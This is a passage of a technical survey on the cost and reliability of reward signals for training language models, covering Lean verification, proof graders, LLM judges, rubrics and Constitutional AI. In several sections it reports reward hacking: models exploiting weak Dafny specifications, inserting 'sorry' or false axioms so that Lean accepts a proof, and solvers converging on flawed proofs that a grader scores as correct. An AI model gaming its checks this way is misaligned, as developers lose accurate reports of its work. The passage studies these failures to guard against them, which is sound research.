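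A second check, against a stronger model, found that label quality depended on the type of step. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for written reasoning. Reasoning made up only 10% of the steps in this check, and *PRO-Step* attributes the low figure to the subjectivity of judging whether a passage adds useful information. But a developer who wants to supervise how an agent reasons needs the reasoning labels most.

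## JURY-RL and DeepSeekMath-V2: checking proofs by program and by model

DeepSeek-AI left proofs out of R1's training because their correctness was hard to determine. Answer matchers check only a final answer and test suites check only programs, but every step of a proof has to hold. Developers have since rewarded proofs using either a proof checker, which accepts only proofs in a formal language, or a language model trained to grade proofs in ordinary prose.

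### Why a quick check can need a slow search

Lean is a programming language and proof checker. A user writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language. The proof is usually a list of commands, called tactics, that simplify the goal until nothing is left to prove. A small core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows the rules of logic.

Checking a Lean proof is usually quick. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that the company Axiom Math built to run Lean at scale. On 5,000 competition-level proofs, a check took a median of 1.05 seconds, and a machine with eight virtual CPUs handled 2.1 proofs per second. This speed depends on keeping Mathlib, Lean's library of over 250,000 theorems, in memory. Reloading it for every proof raised the median to 5.1 seconds.

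Lean can't check an answer written in plain English, though. Suppose a problem asks for the maximum of xy(72 − 3x − 4y) for positive x and y with 3x + 4y < 72, and the policy answers 1152. One language model has to translate the problem and answer into a formal statement that the least upper bound of these values is 1152. Another has to find a proof, for example by showing that x = 8 and y = 6 give 1152 and that no other choice gives more. Each attempt can take thousands of tokens. If every attempt fails, the answer may be wrong, the translation may be bad, or the proof may be too hard to find.

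### JURY-RL: verifying only the majority answer

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, used this procedure to train models on mathematics problems without reference answers. At each step, the policy writes eight rollouts for each of 128 questions. The most common answer to each question goes to the verifier, which has three stages:

1. A 32-billion-parameter model writes up to eight formal translations.
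2. QwQ-32B compares the translations with the original and selects one that matches.
3. A 32-billion-parameter prover makes up to 16 attempts at a proof and stops as soon as Lean accepts one.

Chen and colleagues timed this with a 7-billion-parameter policy. The last row of the table is an estimate that assumes each of the 1,024 rollouts is verified separately.

| Source of the reward | Scoring time | Whole step |
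|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | about 0 s | 100 s |
| 72-billion-parameter judge, majority answers only | 80 s | 180 s |
| Lean, majority answers only | 200 s | 300 s |
| Lean, every rollout | 1,600 s | 1,700 s |

On the same hardware, verifying every rollout would take about 200 × G seconds for groups of G rollouts, or 3,200 seconds for groups of 16. Rollouts with the same answer can share a verification, which reduces the time to 200 seconds times the average number of different answers per question. But minority answers are more often wrong, and a wrong answer usually uses all 16 proof attempts, so each extra verification would probably take longer than average.

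Runs that verified the two or three most common answers reached about the same accuracy as runs that verified only one, around 72% on 5,000 held-out problems. When the majority answer was wrong, 78% to 85% of groups contained no correct rollout. The method missed a correct minority answer in at most 9.3% of groups.

The 200 seconds are for questions and answers that the system hasn't seen before. It stores every verdict, and training makes six passes over 7,500 questions. If the majority answers never changed after the first pass, verification would average 33 seconds per step. In practice they do change, so the average is between 33 and 200 seconds.

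Elapsed time also understates the prover's arithmetic. The prover's responses averaged 5,858 tokens on a set of 500 problems. At that length, 16 failed attempts take about three times as much arithmetic as generating and training on the question's eight rollouts, even if every rollout reaches its 3,072-token limit.

### Accuracy and training results

On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers that the Lean pipeline accepted were correct, compared with 75.9% for the judge. The judge accepted 96.1% of the correct answers, while the Lean pipeline accepted 88.0%. The table shows the average score on nine benchmarks after training with each reward.

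| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Majority answer, unverified | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| 72-billion-parameter judge | 34.0 | 30.9 | 41.6 |
| JURY-RL | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Reference answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

JURY-RL scored 1 to 2.3 points higher than training with the judge and about the same as training with reference answers. On Qwen2.5-7B it tied with reference answers overall, but reference answers gave better results on AIME 2024 (18.3% against 13.8%), while JURY-RL did better on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects (50.0% against 45.1%).

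The time comparison may understate how long the judge takes. The 80 seconds cover only majority answers, but according to the paper's description of its baselines, the judge scored every rollout in the training runs. At the same speed, scoring every rollout would take 640 seconds per step, over three times as long as JURY-RL's verification.

### When no proof turns up

If Lean accepts a proof, the rollouts with the majority answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Without a proof, rewarding the majority anyway would reinforce unchecked answers, and giving every rollout 0 would make the group uninformative. JURY-RL instead uses a fallback called ResZero. Let α be the majority's share of the group, and let z be the fraction of the other minority rollouts that agree with a given minority rollout. The rewards are

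majority rollout: −cα + cα²

minority rollout: α(z − mean z) + cα²

where c is a small constant, set to 0.01. The rewards always add up to zero.

If four rollouts give one answer, three give a second and one gives a third, their rewards are −0.0025, 0.086 and −0.248 respectively. GRPO divides these by their standard deviation, which gives advantages of −0.02, 0.84 and −2.42. It therefore barely penalises the majority answer, reinforces the second most common answer and heavily penalises the third, although the system has verified neither minority answer.

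GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can also undo the effect of choosing a small c. If seven rollouts agree and one differs, the one that differs gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a single success among eight rollouts in ordinary GRPO. A single wrong rollout can therefore be reinforced very strongly when the prover fails on a correct answer.

Even so, ResZero outperformed the alternatives in the experiments. On Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 43.9, compared with 43.2 for zero rewards and 34.2 for rewarding the unproved majority answer. Most of the benefit therefore came from not rewarding that answer. Across the three models, ResZero scored an average of 1.3 points higher than zero rewards.

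It seems possible to save compute by skipping verification when all eight rollouts agree, since the group is uninformative whether or not Lean accepts the answer.

### Proving the wrong statement

Lean's kernel doesn't accept false theorems, yet 15.5% of the answers that the pipeline accepted were wrong. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to errors in translating problems into Lean. In their tests, about one in eight of the translations that QwQ-32B approved did not match the original problem. The formal verifier thus depends on a language model to judge the translations, which Lean can't check.

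These errors may matter more as training goes on. The share of questions with an accepted majority answer rose from 53.0% to 70.7% over 400 steps, while the share with a correct majority answer rose from 50.9% to 67.9%. If 15.5% of accepted answers were wrong throughout, the pipeline accepted about 17% of wrong majority answers at the start and 34% at the end. The policy may have learned answers that pass because of faulty translations, or the questions it still got wrong may have been the ones with faulty translations.

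In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks that a program meets its formal specification. The share of programs that passed rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models were exploiting gaps in the specifications instead of solving the intended problems. After Tan removed the weak specifications and let the models revise their programs using the verifier's feedback, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Good specifications can take a lot of expert work. Tan cites a project in which mathematicians needed a month to translate the statement of one key theorem into Lean.

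A policy that writes its own Lean code can cheat in other ways. A file can compile even if it contains "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, adds a false axiom, or proves an easier theorem instead. Xin and colleagues offer a stricter check that rejects all of these, with a median time of 0.97 seconds on 1,000 real requests. This check doesn't stop a program from inserting unchecked statements directly into Lean's environment. A tool called Comparator does, but its median time was 95.7 seconds. The two agreed on all 938 requests that Comparator finished within ten minutes, so the faster check was adequate for that sample, though reinforcement learning could still find an attack that ordinary use doesn't reveal.

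### When the policy writes formal proofs

If the problems are already in Lean and the policy writes the proofs, training needs no translation or separate prover, but checking can still take a large part of each step. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026), Milikic, Bamas and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter prover with GRPO on 1,024 proofs per step. With 64 Lean workers and a limit of 60 seconds per proof, checking took 420 seconds of a 1,050-second step, a rate of about 2.4 proofs per second.

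More CPUs would not have helped much in this setup. In a separate test, going from 32 to 64 workers raised throughput by 15%, and going to 96 added less than 1%, because the slowest proofs determined when a batch finished. A shorter time limit speeds up checking but rejects more correct proofs. When Milikic and colleagues rechecked 870 timed-out proofs with a limit of ten minutes each, the checker reached a verdict on 797, and 58% of those were valid.

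They therefore trained two language models to predict Lean's verdict. An 8-billion-parameter model first rejects proofs that are unlikely to pass, and a 4-billion-parameter model then predicts Lean's messages for the rest. Both run on the training GPUs while Lean works on the CPUs. After about 90 seconds, the system keeps the verdicts Lean has already returned, about 43% of the total, and uses predictions for the others.

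| Reward | Scoring time | Whole step | miniF2F, one attempt | miniF2F, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 53.8% | 72.8% |
| Lean, 60-second limit | 420 s | 1,050 s | 62.4% | 71.3% |
| Lean and predictions | 90 s | 720 s | 62.2% | 72.4% |
| Lean, 13-second limit | 90 s | 720 s | 59.8% | 69.7% |

On miniF2F, a benchmark of formal competition problems, the mixed reward did about as well as Lean alone and shortened each training step by 31%. But the predictors were trained on 4.84 million programs labeled with Lean's verdicts. At the speeds the researchers measured on other proofs, 64 workers would take 10 to 67 days to check that many. Even 10 days equals the time saved over about 2,600 training steps, so the approach makes most sense if many runs share the predictors.

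Training the policy also increased the share of invalid proofs that the predictors accepted, from 17.8% at step 25 to 28.9% at step 250. With weaker predictors, the share reached 74.1% and 99.6%, even though Lean supplied part of the reward.

Lean can also give feedback on individual steps. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean's error log to score each tactic, so the check that scores a proof also supplies step labels. This avoids the sampled completions that made Math-Shepherd's labels so compute-intensive. However, a valid tactic may not bring the proof closer to completion.

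### DeepSeekMath-V2: grading the grader

Most mathematical writing is not in Lean. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to grade ordinary written proofs and used its grades as the reward for a policy that writes proofs. They collected 17,503 competition problems, generated proofs and had mathematical experts grade a sample of them. The experts gave 1 to a complete proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor gaps and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one.

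The grader writes an analysis of a proof's problems and then a grade. In reinforcement learning, its reward was 1 − |its grade − the expert's grade| if it used the required format. The grader could therefore get the full reward for giving a flawed proof the right grade, even if the flaws it described were invented.

Shao and colleagues added meta-verification, a second check of whether the flaws the grader reports exist and justify its grade. Experts rated a set of the grader's analyses, and the researchers trained another model to predict those ratings. They then multiplied the grader's reward by this model's rating, which raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the same model, with no loss of grading accuracy. The final grader learned both to grade proofs and to check analyses.

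The policy writes a proof followed by an assessment of its own work. Its reward, if the format is right, is

0.76 × proof grade + 0.24 × (1 − |own grade − proof grade|) × quality of the self-assessment

A policy that writes a worthless proof gets 0.24 if it says so in a perfect analysis, and 0 if it claims that the proof is complete. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1. Developers rarely build honesty about errors directly into the reward like this, and it requires an additional grading.

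Each rollout therefore needs at least two gradings, one for the proof and one for the self-assessment. If the grader is as large as the policy, and each grading is as long as the text it reads, the two gradings add 8PT to the 10PT base. A value network the same size as the policy adds as much compute, but grading takes much longer because the grader has to generate text.

### Grading compute in place of human labels

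As the policy improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the grader needed new training examples. Labelling them by hand became slower. Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with repeated grading:

1. The grader writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, it writes m meta-verifications, and a majority of them must confirm the flaw.
3. If at least k confirmed analyses give the lowest grade, the proof gets that grade. If no reported flaw survives, it gets 1. The system discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

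Repeating the analysis helps because a single one can easily miss a subtle mistake. If each analysis has a 30% chance of finding the mistake, eight independent analyses all miss it 6% of the time, and 16 all miss it 0.3% of the time. The analyses aren't fully independent, though, because they can all miss a mistake beyond the model's ability to detect.

Each proof needs n written gradings, plus m more for every analysis that reports a flaw. With n = 16 and m = 4, a proof in which half the analyses report a flaw needs 16 + 8 × 4 = 48 gradings. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and spot checks showed good agreement with experts.

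Shao and colleagues don't publish n, m or k, or the GPU-hours for training, but they do give the number of gradings per proof in their evaluations: eight in the basic tests, 32 in tests of repeated revision, and 64 in the most intensive search. That search starts with 64 proofs and 4,096 gradings per problem, then runs for up to 16 rounds, each producing 512 revised proofs. If every revised proof is graded 64 times, one problem can require over half a million gradings. With this search, the model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), according to human experts.

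Smaller models can be trained with a version of this method that uses much less compute. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, call DeepSeek's approach, which uses a 685-billion-parameter model, expensive and hard to reproduce. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy and chose GPT-OSS-20B as the grader because it was faster than a model six times its size and graded nearly as well. Gemini 3 Pro had written a marking scheme for each problem in advance. Each training step used 1,024 rollouts, with seven nodes for generation and four for training. Reinforcement learning raised the score on one proof benchmark from 33.3% to 44.9%, but on another only from 39.5% to 40.0%.

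Preparing the problems also took substantial compute. Qu and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each of about 5,000 problems by generating and grading 128 attempts at it. This required about 640,000 graded rollouts, the same number as in about 625 training steps.

### What each kind of verdict covers

JURY-RL checks only the policy's final answer. Lean checks a proof that the prover writes itself, so a rollout that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning gets the full reward. DeepSeekMath-V2's grader evaluates the policy's argument, which is a major advantage for a developer who wants to supervise how a model reasons. The method also doesn't require the subject to be easy to formalise. JURY-RL has to translate each problem into Lean, and its translator produced a valid statement for 95% of ordinary competition problems but only 67% of those from AIME 2025.

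A model grader can reward persuasive mistakes. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes systems in which a solver keeps revising a proof in response to a grader's comments. These systems can settle on a flawed proof that the grader scores as largely or completely correct, which the paper compares to reward hacking. Grading the proof more times with the same model would not necessarily fix this.

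The experts' marks for DeepSeekMath-V2 are evidence against wholesale exploitation, since they didn't come from the grader that trained the policy. Qu and colleagues also had an experienced evaluator review some of QED-Nano's proofs and found no clear reward hacking, although the automatic grades were occasionally a little generous. But those grades came from Gemini 3 Pro, the benchmark grader, so the review didn't test whether the policy had learned to exploit GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller grader that supplied its rewards.

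## Language-model judges as the reward

DeepSeek needed marks from experts to train its proof grader. For many other tasks, developers instead prompt an existing language model to grade the policy's responses. The prompt can set almost any aim that a person could put into words, such as sound medical advice or staying in character, and a developer can change the aim by editing the prompt. Changing the aim of InstructGPT's reward model would have required new rankings.

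A language-model judge generates its verdict one token at a time, often after lengthy reasoning, whereas a scalar reward model outputs a number after a single pass.

### The arithmetic of a written verdict

For a judge with J parameters, reading the T response tokens in a batch takes 2JT operations. Each token it writes takes another 2J. If it writes a quarter as many tokens as it reads, the total is

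2JT + 2J × T/4 = 2.5JT

The formula leaves out the judge's instructions and the original prompt, which are usually short compared with a 4,000-token response. The table applies it to the 8-billion-parameter policy, with its base of 10PT per step.

| Judge | Reading only | Reading and writing | Added to the 10PT base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion active parameters | 0.75PT | 0.94PT | 9% |
| 8 billion | 2PT | 2.5PT | 25% |
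| 70 billion | 17.5PT | 21.9PT | 219% |

Writing the verdicts takes only a quarter as much computation as reading the responses, but it takes longer. At the speeds Iso and colleagues measured, an equal-sized judge would need about 18 seconds to read the responses and another 33 to write its verdicts, nearly three times as long in total as a scalar reward model of the same size would take.

One way to save this time is to have the judge write nothing. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) asks the judge whether a solution is correct and computes the reward from the scores it gives to "Yes" and "No" as the next token. This reduces the arithmetic to 2JT, but the judge can't reason before it answers. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) keeps the reasoning but replaces its text with compressed vectors. The judge still has to produce the vectors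 one after another, so the time saved depends on how many fewer vectors there are than there would be text tokens.

### Rubrics and the number of calls

Many developers now divide the grade into a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways to turn one into a reward. In the explicit version, the judge decides separately whether the response meets each criterion, and a program combines the verdicts. With positive weights, the reward is

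(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. In the implicit version, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives one overall score.

If each criterion is scored in a separate call, the judge processes the same response many times. Repeated votes have the same effect, and in pairwise comparisons the judge processes two responses per call. With prompt caching, the serving software avoids much of this repetition by storing its intermediate results for a text and reusing them when another request begins with the same text. The prompt therefore has to put the response before the criterion.

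The next table assumes 4,000-token responses in groups of eight, and 1,000 written tokens per call unless it states otherwise.

| Way of judging | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| One call per response | 2.5JT | 2.5JT |
| Ten criteria, one call each, 100 written tokens per call | 20.5JT | 2.5JT |
| Ten criteria, one call each | 25JT | 7JT |
| Five votes on each response | 12.5JT | 4.5JT |
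| One comparison for every pair in the group | 15.75JT | 10.5JT |

Caching saves less on comparisons because the judge can reuse intermediate results only for the response that comes first. Those for the second response depend on the first, so the judge has to recompute them for every pair. Even with caching, comparing all the pairs with an equal-sized judge would double the arithmetic of a training step.

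Judging each criterion in a separate call raises the price by less than the number of requests would suggest. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) evaluated existing responses with a judge called Luna, which cost $1.84 with one call per criterion and $1.01 with one call per rubric, a ratio of 1.82. Without caching, the ratio would have been 2.36. The paper attributes most of the difference between the increase in requests and the increase in cost to output tokens, since the judge has to write something about every criterion either way.

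A joint call saves more when the rollouts are long. *RubricEM* (2026) trained an agent on batches of 32 questions with eight rollouts each, in a run that used 10,368 H100 GPU-hours. Each batch required 288 judge calls, one per question to write rubrics and one per rollout to score all its stages. The paper estimates that this reduced the judge's API cost by 60% to 70% compared with an earlier system that resent the long rollout for every rubric.

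How a developer calls the judge may also affect how useful the rewards are. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) assesses judging protocols partly by how often they give the same reward to two responses in a group, or to the whole group. If joint calls made uninformative groups more common, generating extra responses could easily use up the compute saved on judging.

Some methods compromise between one judge call and many. The 8-billion-parameter judge in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) evaluates up to four criteria per request. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) tested using only half the criteria, which cut judge requests by 49%.

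Writing the rubrics also costs money. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), an agent wrote a rubric for each of 100 software repairs. The median rubric would have cost $1.16 without caching, 4.6 times its cost with caching. A developer can reuse a rubric for every rollout on the same task, but the judge has to grade each new rollout. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports that these calls to the judge dominate the running time.

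### Paying for votes and comparisons

Language-model judges often give different verdicts when they grade the same response more than once. *RAR^2* (2026), from Tencent's Hunyuan team, measured this by having gpt-oss-120b grade each response five times on every criterion. With 16 rollouts per prompt, each criterion needed 80 verdicts. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, unstable criteria made up more than 40% of the training signal.

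If φ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same response, the share of the variation in average verdicts that reflects real differences between responses is

Kφ / (1 + (K − 1)φ)

where K is the number of votes. With φ = 0.2, one vote gives a share of 0.2, five votes give 0.56 and twenty give 0.83. Votes therefore have diminishing returns, while the tokens the judge has to write grow in proportion to their number.

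*RAR^2* uses the votes to estimate how likely it is that this share is at least one half. It drops criteria for which the probability is too low, except those the developer wants to protect. With the filter, the average benchmark score of a 4-billion-parameter policy was 33.7, compared with 30.6 for ordinary rubric rewards. The ordinary rewards also averaged repeated votes, so the experiment shows that the filter helped, but not that five votes are worth the extra compute. When the judge always chose its most likely next token, its verdicts were more stable, but their agreement with experts fell by more than 15%.

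Comparisons make better use of extra calls in at least one experiment. In *MatrixReward*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with eight rollouts per prompt and three to five criteria. Eight rollouts form 28 pairs, so comparing every pair takes 84 to 140 requests per prompt if each criterion is judged separately, or 28 if all are judged together. Over the run's 7,680 prompts (2,560, used three times), judging criteria separately takes about 645,000 to 1.1 million requests, and judging them together takes about 215,000.

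Judging each criterion separately gave an average score of 63.0 on four benchmarks of open-ended writing and conversation, and judging the criteria jointly gave 62.2. When the same method scored each response independently instead of comparing responses, the average was 57.9. Comparing responses therefore added about four points, while splitting each comparison by criterion added less than one point but required three to five times as many requests.

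However, the model that judged the training rollouts, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, also graded the benchmarks, so some of the improvement may come from the policy learning the judge's preferences. The judge is a mixture of experts with 3 billion active parameters, which reduces the compute needed for large numbers of calls. By the formula, one call per response adds only 9% to the arithmetic of an 8-billion-parameter policy, although the judge's weights take up 70 GB.

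### Waiting for an outside judge

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Silence the Judge*, compared a GPT-4o judge with programs that check answers against a reference. They trained each policy on a single GPU, one prompt at a time, with eight rollouts per prompt. The table gives the time for one pass over 2,000 GSM8K problems or 3,000 MATH problems.

| Problems and policy | Programs | GPT-4o | Increase per prompt | Judge's share of time |
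|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 0.6 billion | 435 min | 768 min | 10 s | 43% |
| GSM8K, 4 billion | 651 min | 1,412 min | 23 s | 54% |
| MATH, 0.6 billion | 723 min | 1,224 min | 10 s | 41% |
| MATH, 4 billion | 1,085 min | 2,357 min | 25 s | 54% |

The paper's text gives the judge's share as 58% to 63%, which is higher than its timings imply. The paper attributes this share to a limit of two requests per second and a delay of one to two minutes per call. The researchers chose the limit to imitate scarce resources. Eight requests take four seconds at that rate, so the limit explains only four of the 10 to 25 extra seconds per prompt. Those four seconds are about 8% to 17% of total training time.

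The stated delay doesn't fit the timings. If the verdicts for each prompt took a minute, 2,000 prompts would take 2,000 minutes, longer than any of the GSM8K runs. The actual delay must have been much shorter, unless calls for different prompts overlapped. The extra time also grew with the size of the policy, although the judge and the limit stayed the same. Other differences between the runs, such as response length, may have contributed.

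A limit of two requests per second would slow a larger run far more. Grading the 1,024 responses in the 8-billion-parameter example would take 512 seconds, compared with 185 for the rest of the step. The asynchronous version produces about 14 responses per second, seven times as many as the limit allows. A developer planning to use a paid judge therefore has to check the provider's rate limit as well as its price.

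On GSM8K, policies trained on GPT-4o's verdicts scored 5 to 8 points lower than those trained on the programs' verdicts. On MATH, the two larger policies did better with the judge, but the 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained with programs scored only 42%, compared with 56% for the 0.6-billion-parameter one. Something probably went wrong in that run, so the MATH results are weak evidence of which reward is better.

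### A judge on the developer's own GPUs

A developer can avoid rate limits by running an open-weight judge locally. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to stay in character as patients, students and conversation partners (*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). A 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged whether each line fitted the character's description.

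The judge occupied two H200 GPUs, while the policy, the value network and the generation software could run on one. PPO training took about ten hours, so the judge used about 20 of the 30 GPU-hours. On H100s, which have less memory, the judge needed two GPUs and everything else needed three. By the usual estimate, the policy and value network would need 256 GB for model state, far more than one H200 holds, so running them on one GPU must have required some memory-saving method.

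The assumption that a judge writes a quarter as much as it reads underestimates its writing for short lines of dialogue. In the published examples, the judge's explanation is often about as long as the line. A judge that reads and writes equal amounts uses 4JT, or 35PT with these model sizes, before counting the compute for reading the character's description. By comparison, PPO with a reference model and an equal-sized value network uses 20PT.

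What the judge checked also made a large difference to the amount of compute. Checking each line against the character's description takes one verdict per line. Checking it against every earlier line by the same speaker takes n(n − 1)/2 verdicts for n lines, or 435 instead of 30 if the character speaks 30 times. Abdulhai and colleagues trained only with the first check, partly because it needs less compute, but they ran both checks on the initial dataset of 1,200 conversations. Generating and scoring that dataset took two to three days on two GPUs for each type of character, or 96 to 144 GPU-hours, several times as much as the reinforcement learning that followed.

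The judge agreed with human raters on roughly 77% to 80% of lines, somewhat more often than the raters agreed with each other. After training, the simulated patients' consistency score rose from 0.66 to 0.90. Supervised fine-tuning had lowered it to 0.56.

### Sharing GPUs between the policy and the judge

If a judge has its own GPUs, they sit idle while the policy trains. Instead, the policy and the judge can take turns on all the GPUs. *G-Core* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Tencent does this when it trains models for its messaging app WeChat. When generation ends, the software moves the policy's weights to CPU memory and loads the judge. Swapping a 32-billion-parameter model takes 30 to 60 seconds. This matters little if generation and training take tens of minutes, but it would add 16% to 32% to a 185-second step.

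Dynamic sampling makes swapping more of a problem because only the judge's scores show whether a group is informative. Each round of replacement rollouts therefore requires another model swap and another wait for the slowest responses. Tencent addresses this by dividing the GPUs between the policy and the judge during generation and scoring, then using all of them for the update.

In *WeChat-YATT*, Wu, He and colleagues (2025) measured the effect with a 3-billion-parameter policy and a 1.5-billion-parameter judge. In the divided arrangement, the policy sends finished responses to the judge while still generating others. The times cover generation and scoring.

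| Rollouts rejected | Taking turns on all GPUs | Divided GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39.7 s | 30.1 s |
| 20% | 47.0 s | 39.4 s |
| 30% | 56.8 s | 46.3 s |
| 40% | 69.1 s | 53.7 s |

Setting aside a separate group of GPUs for scoring saved 16% to 24%. *StageBreaker* had found that such a group slowed the training of video models, but in that case the scoring GPUs were idle for most of each step. Tencent's system returns its scoring GPUs to the policy for the update.

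The best division of GPUs changes during training as responses and verdicts get longer, so the software searches for it at regular intervals. It times two divisions, rules out the part of the range beyond the slower one, and repeats. This search gave shorter generation times than dividing the GPUs in proportion to model size.

Without dynamic sampling, having the judge and the policy take turns on all the GPUs can be faster than permanently splitting the GPUs between them. On 16 GPUs, taking turns cut training time by 59% compared with veRL, another training framework, which gave the judge and the policy eight GPUs each. Doubling the GPUs available for every stage should cut training time by at most about half, so other differences between the two frameworks probably contributed.

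The gain from better placement was only 20% when a judge with 72 billion parameters graded a policy with 1.5 billion. By the formula, a judge 48 times the size of the policy takes 120PT per step, twelve times the base, and scoring was the bottleneck. Better placement can keep GPUs busy, but it doesn't reduce this compute. Scoring even took slightly longer on 32 shared GPUs than on 24 dedicated ones, because of the time spent loading the judge.

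### Smaller judges

Training a small model to judge well reduces the compute more directly. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained judges with 4 and 12 billion parameters that write a critique of two responses and then choose one. If each response needs one judgement, these judges add about 13% and 38% to the base compute of the 8-billion-parameter example, compared with 219% for a 70-billion-parameter judge. Comparing more pairs would raise both figures.

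Such judges are hard to train because a random choice between two responses is right half the time. Rewarding only the choice, as the training of earlier judges like DeepSeek-GRM largely did, therefore also reinforces bad critiques. Li and colleagues had 12,000 comparisons with critiques written by people, and another 48,000 that recorded only which response was better. They used the human critiques to train a helper model that lists the points a critique should cover and checks each one. The quality of a critique is

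2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m is the number of points it gets right, u the number it leaves out and e the number it gets wrong. A critique with three points right, one missing and one wrong scores 0.67. The judge gets no reward for choosing the wrong response, and gets 1 plus a bonus for the quality of its critique if it chooses correctly. Developers don't need the helper after training, so the finished judge is no more expensive to run than others of its size.

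This improved the judges' accuracy on all seven benchmarks. But the benchmarks measure accuracy on a fixed set of responses, and training will push the policy toward responses that the judge gets wrong.

A developer can also let the policy grade its own rollouts. This takes about 2.5PT and requires no additional weights in memory if the current policy does the grading. But a model is likely to overlook mistakes in its own work for the same reasons it made them. The grading standard also shifts whenever an update changes the policy.

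### Rewards without labels or judges

Some methods use neither judges nor reference answers and compute the reward from the policy's internal state. Zhang and colleagues proposed one such method to replace GPT-4o. It takes the vector that the policy computes at the last token of each response in a group of eight. It then finds a weighted centre of the eight vectors, giving less weight to outliers, and rewards responses whose vectors are close to that centre. The vectors already exist after generation, so the reward takes almost no extra compute.

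Training with this reward was about twice as fast as with GPT-4o, but no faster than with programs that check answers. The method assumes that correct responses cluster together. The main demonstration used a problem that the policy solved in 913 of 1,000 attempts, so the centre was almost certain to fall among the correct responses. If most attempts at a problem made the same mistake, the method would probably reward it.

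Other internal signals need more compute than a programmatic verifier. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (Wen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rewards responses that would change the policy's weights only slightly if it trained on them. Measuring that change takes a forward and a backward pass for every response, or 6PT, which is more than an equal-sized judge needs. The paper compares this reward on a 7-billion-parameter policy with an exact-match program and with INTUITOR, which rewards the policy's confidence.

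| Reward | GPU-hours | Average accuracy in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with reference answers | 20.6 | 67.1% |
| The policy's confidence | 31.7 | 66.5% |
| Size of the weight change | 28.7 | 69.8% |
| The same, for the output layer only | 22.3 | |

The label-free rewards used 9% to 54% more GPU-hours than exact matching. They save the work of collecting answers, but these mathematics problems already had answers.

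These rewards are also easy to exploit. Accuracy under the confidence reward rose at first and then declined, and the responses with the highest rewards became less likely to be correct. The gradient reward favours long responses because the effects of different tokens partly cancel out. Wen and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the gradient's size by the square root of the response length. Without the correction, a 3-billion-parameter policy learned to write longer and longer responses, and its average accuracy in mathematics was 20.7%, compared with 59.1% with the correction.

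A more basic limitation is that these signals contain no information about what the developer wants. A policy can be confident in a dishonest answer, and eight responses to a dangerous request can all give the same harmful answer. Rewarding confidence or agreement can bring out abilities the policy already has, but changing how it behaves requires a reward that distinguishes the behaviour the developer wants from the behaviour they don't. For most kinds of behaviour, that reward still has to come from a judge, a trained reward model or human labels.

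## Written principles as a reward

A reward for how a model behaves, rather than whether it succeeds, often starts from written rules. The compute it needs depends on whether a model applies the rules once, to label data before training, or on every rollout during training. Besta and colleagues call the first method reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) and the second direct RLAIF. Anthropic and OpenAI tried both between 2022 and 2024.

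### Constitutional AI: labels made in advance

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, describe how Anthropic trained a chat assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harmfulness. The rules were short principles in plain English. One of them asks which response "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Training had five steps:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers prompts that people or models wrote to provoke harmful responses. It criticises its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it, four times in a row. Anthropic fine-tunes a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.
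2. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt.
3. A feedback model reads both responses and one of 16 principles, chosen at random, as a multiple-choice question. The probabilities it gives to the two options become the label.
4. Anthropic trains a preference model (a reward model trained on comparisons, as in InstructGPT) on 182,831 of these labels and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.
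5. Reinforcement learning uses the preference model's score as the reward.

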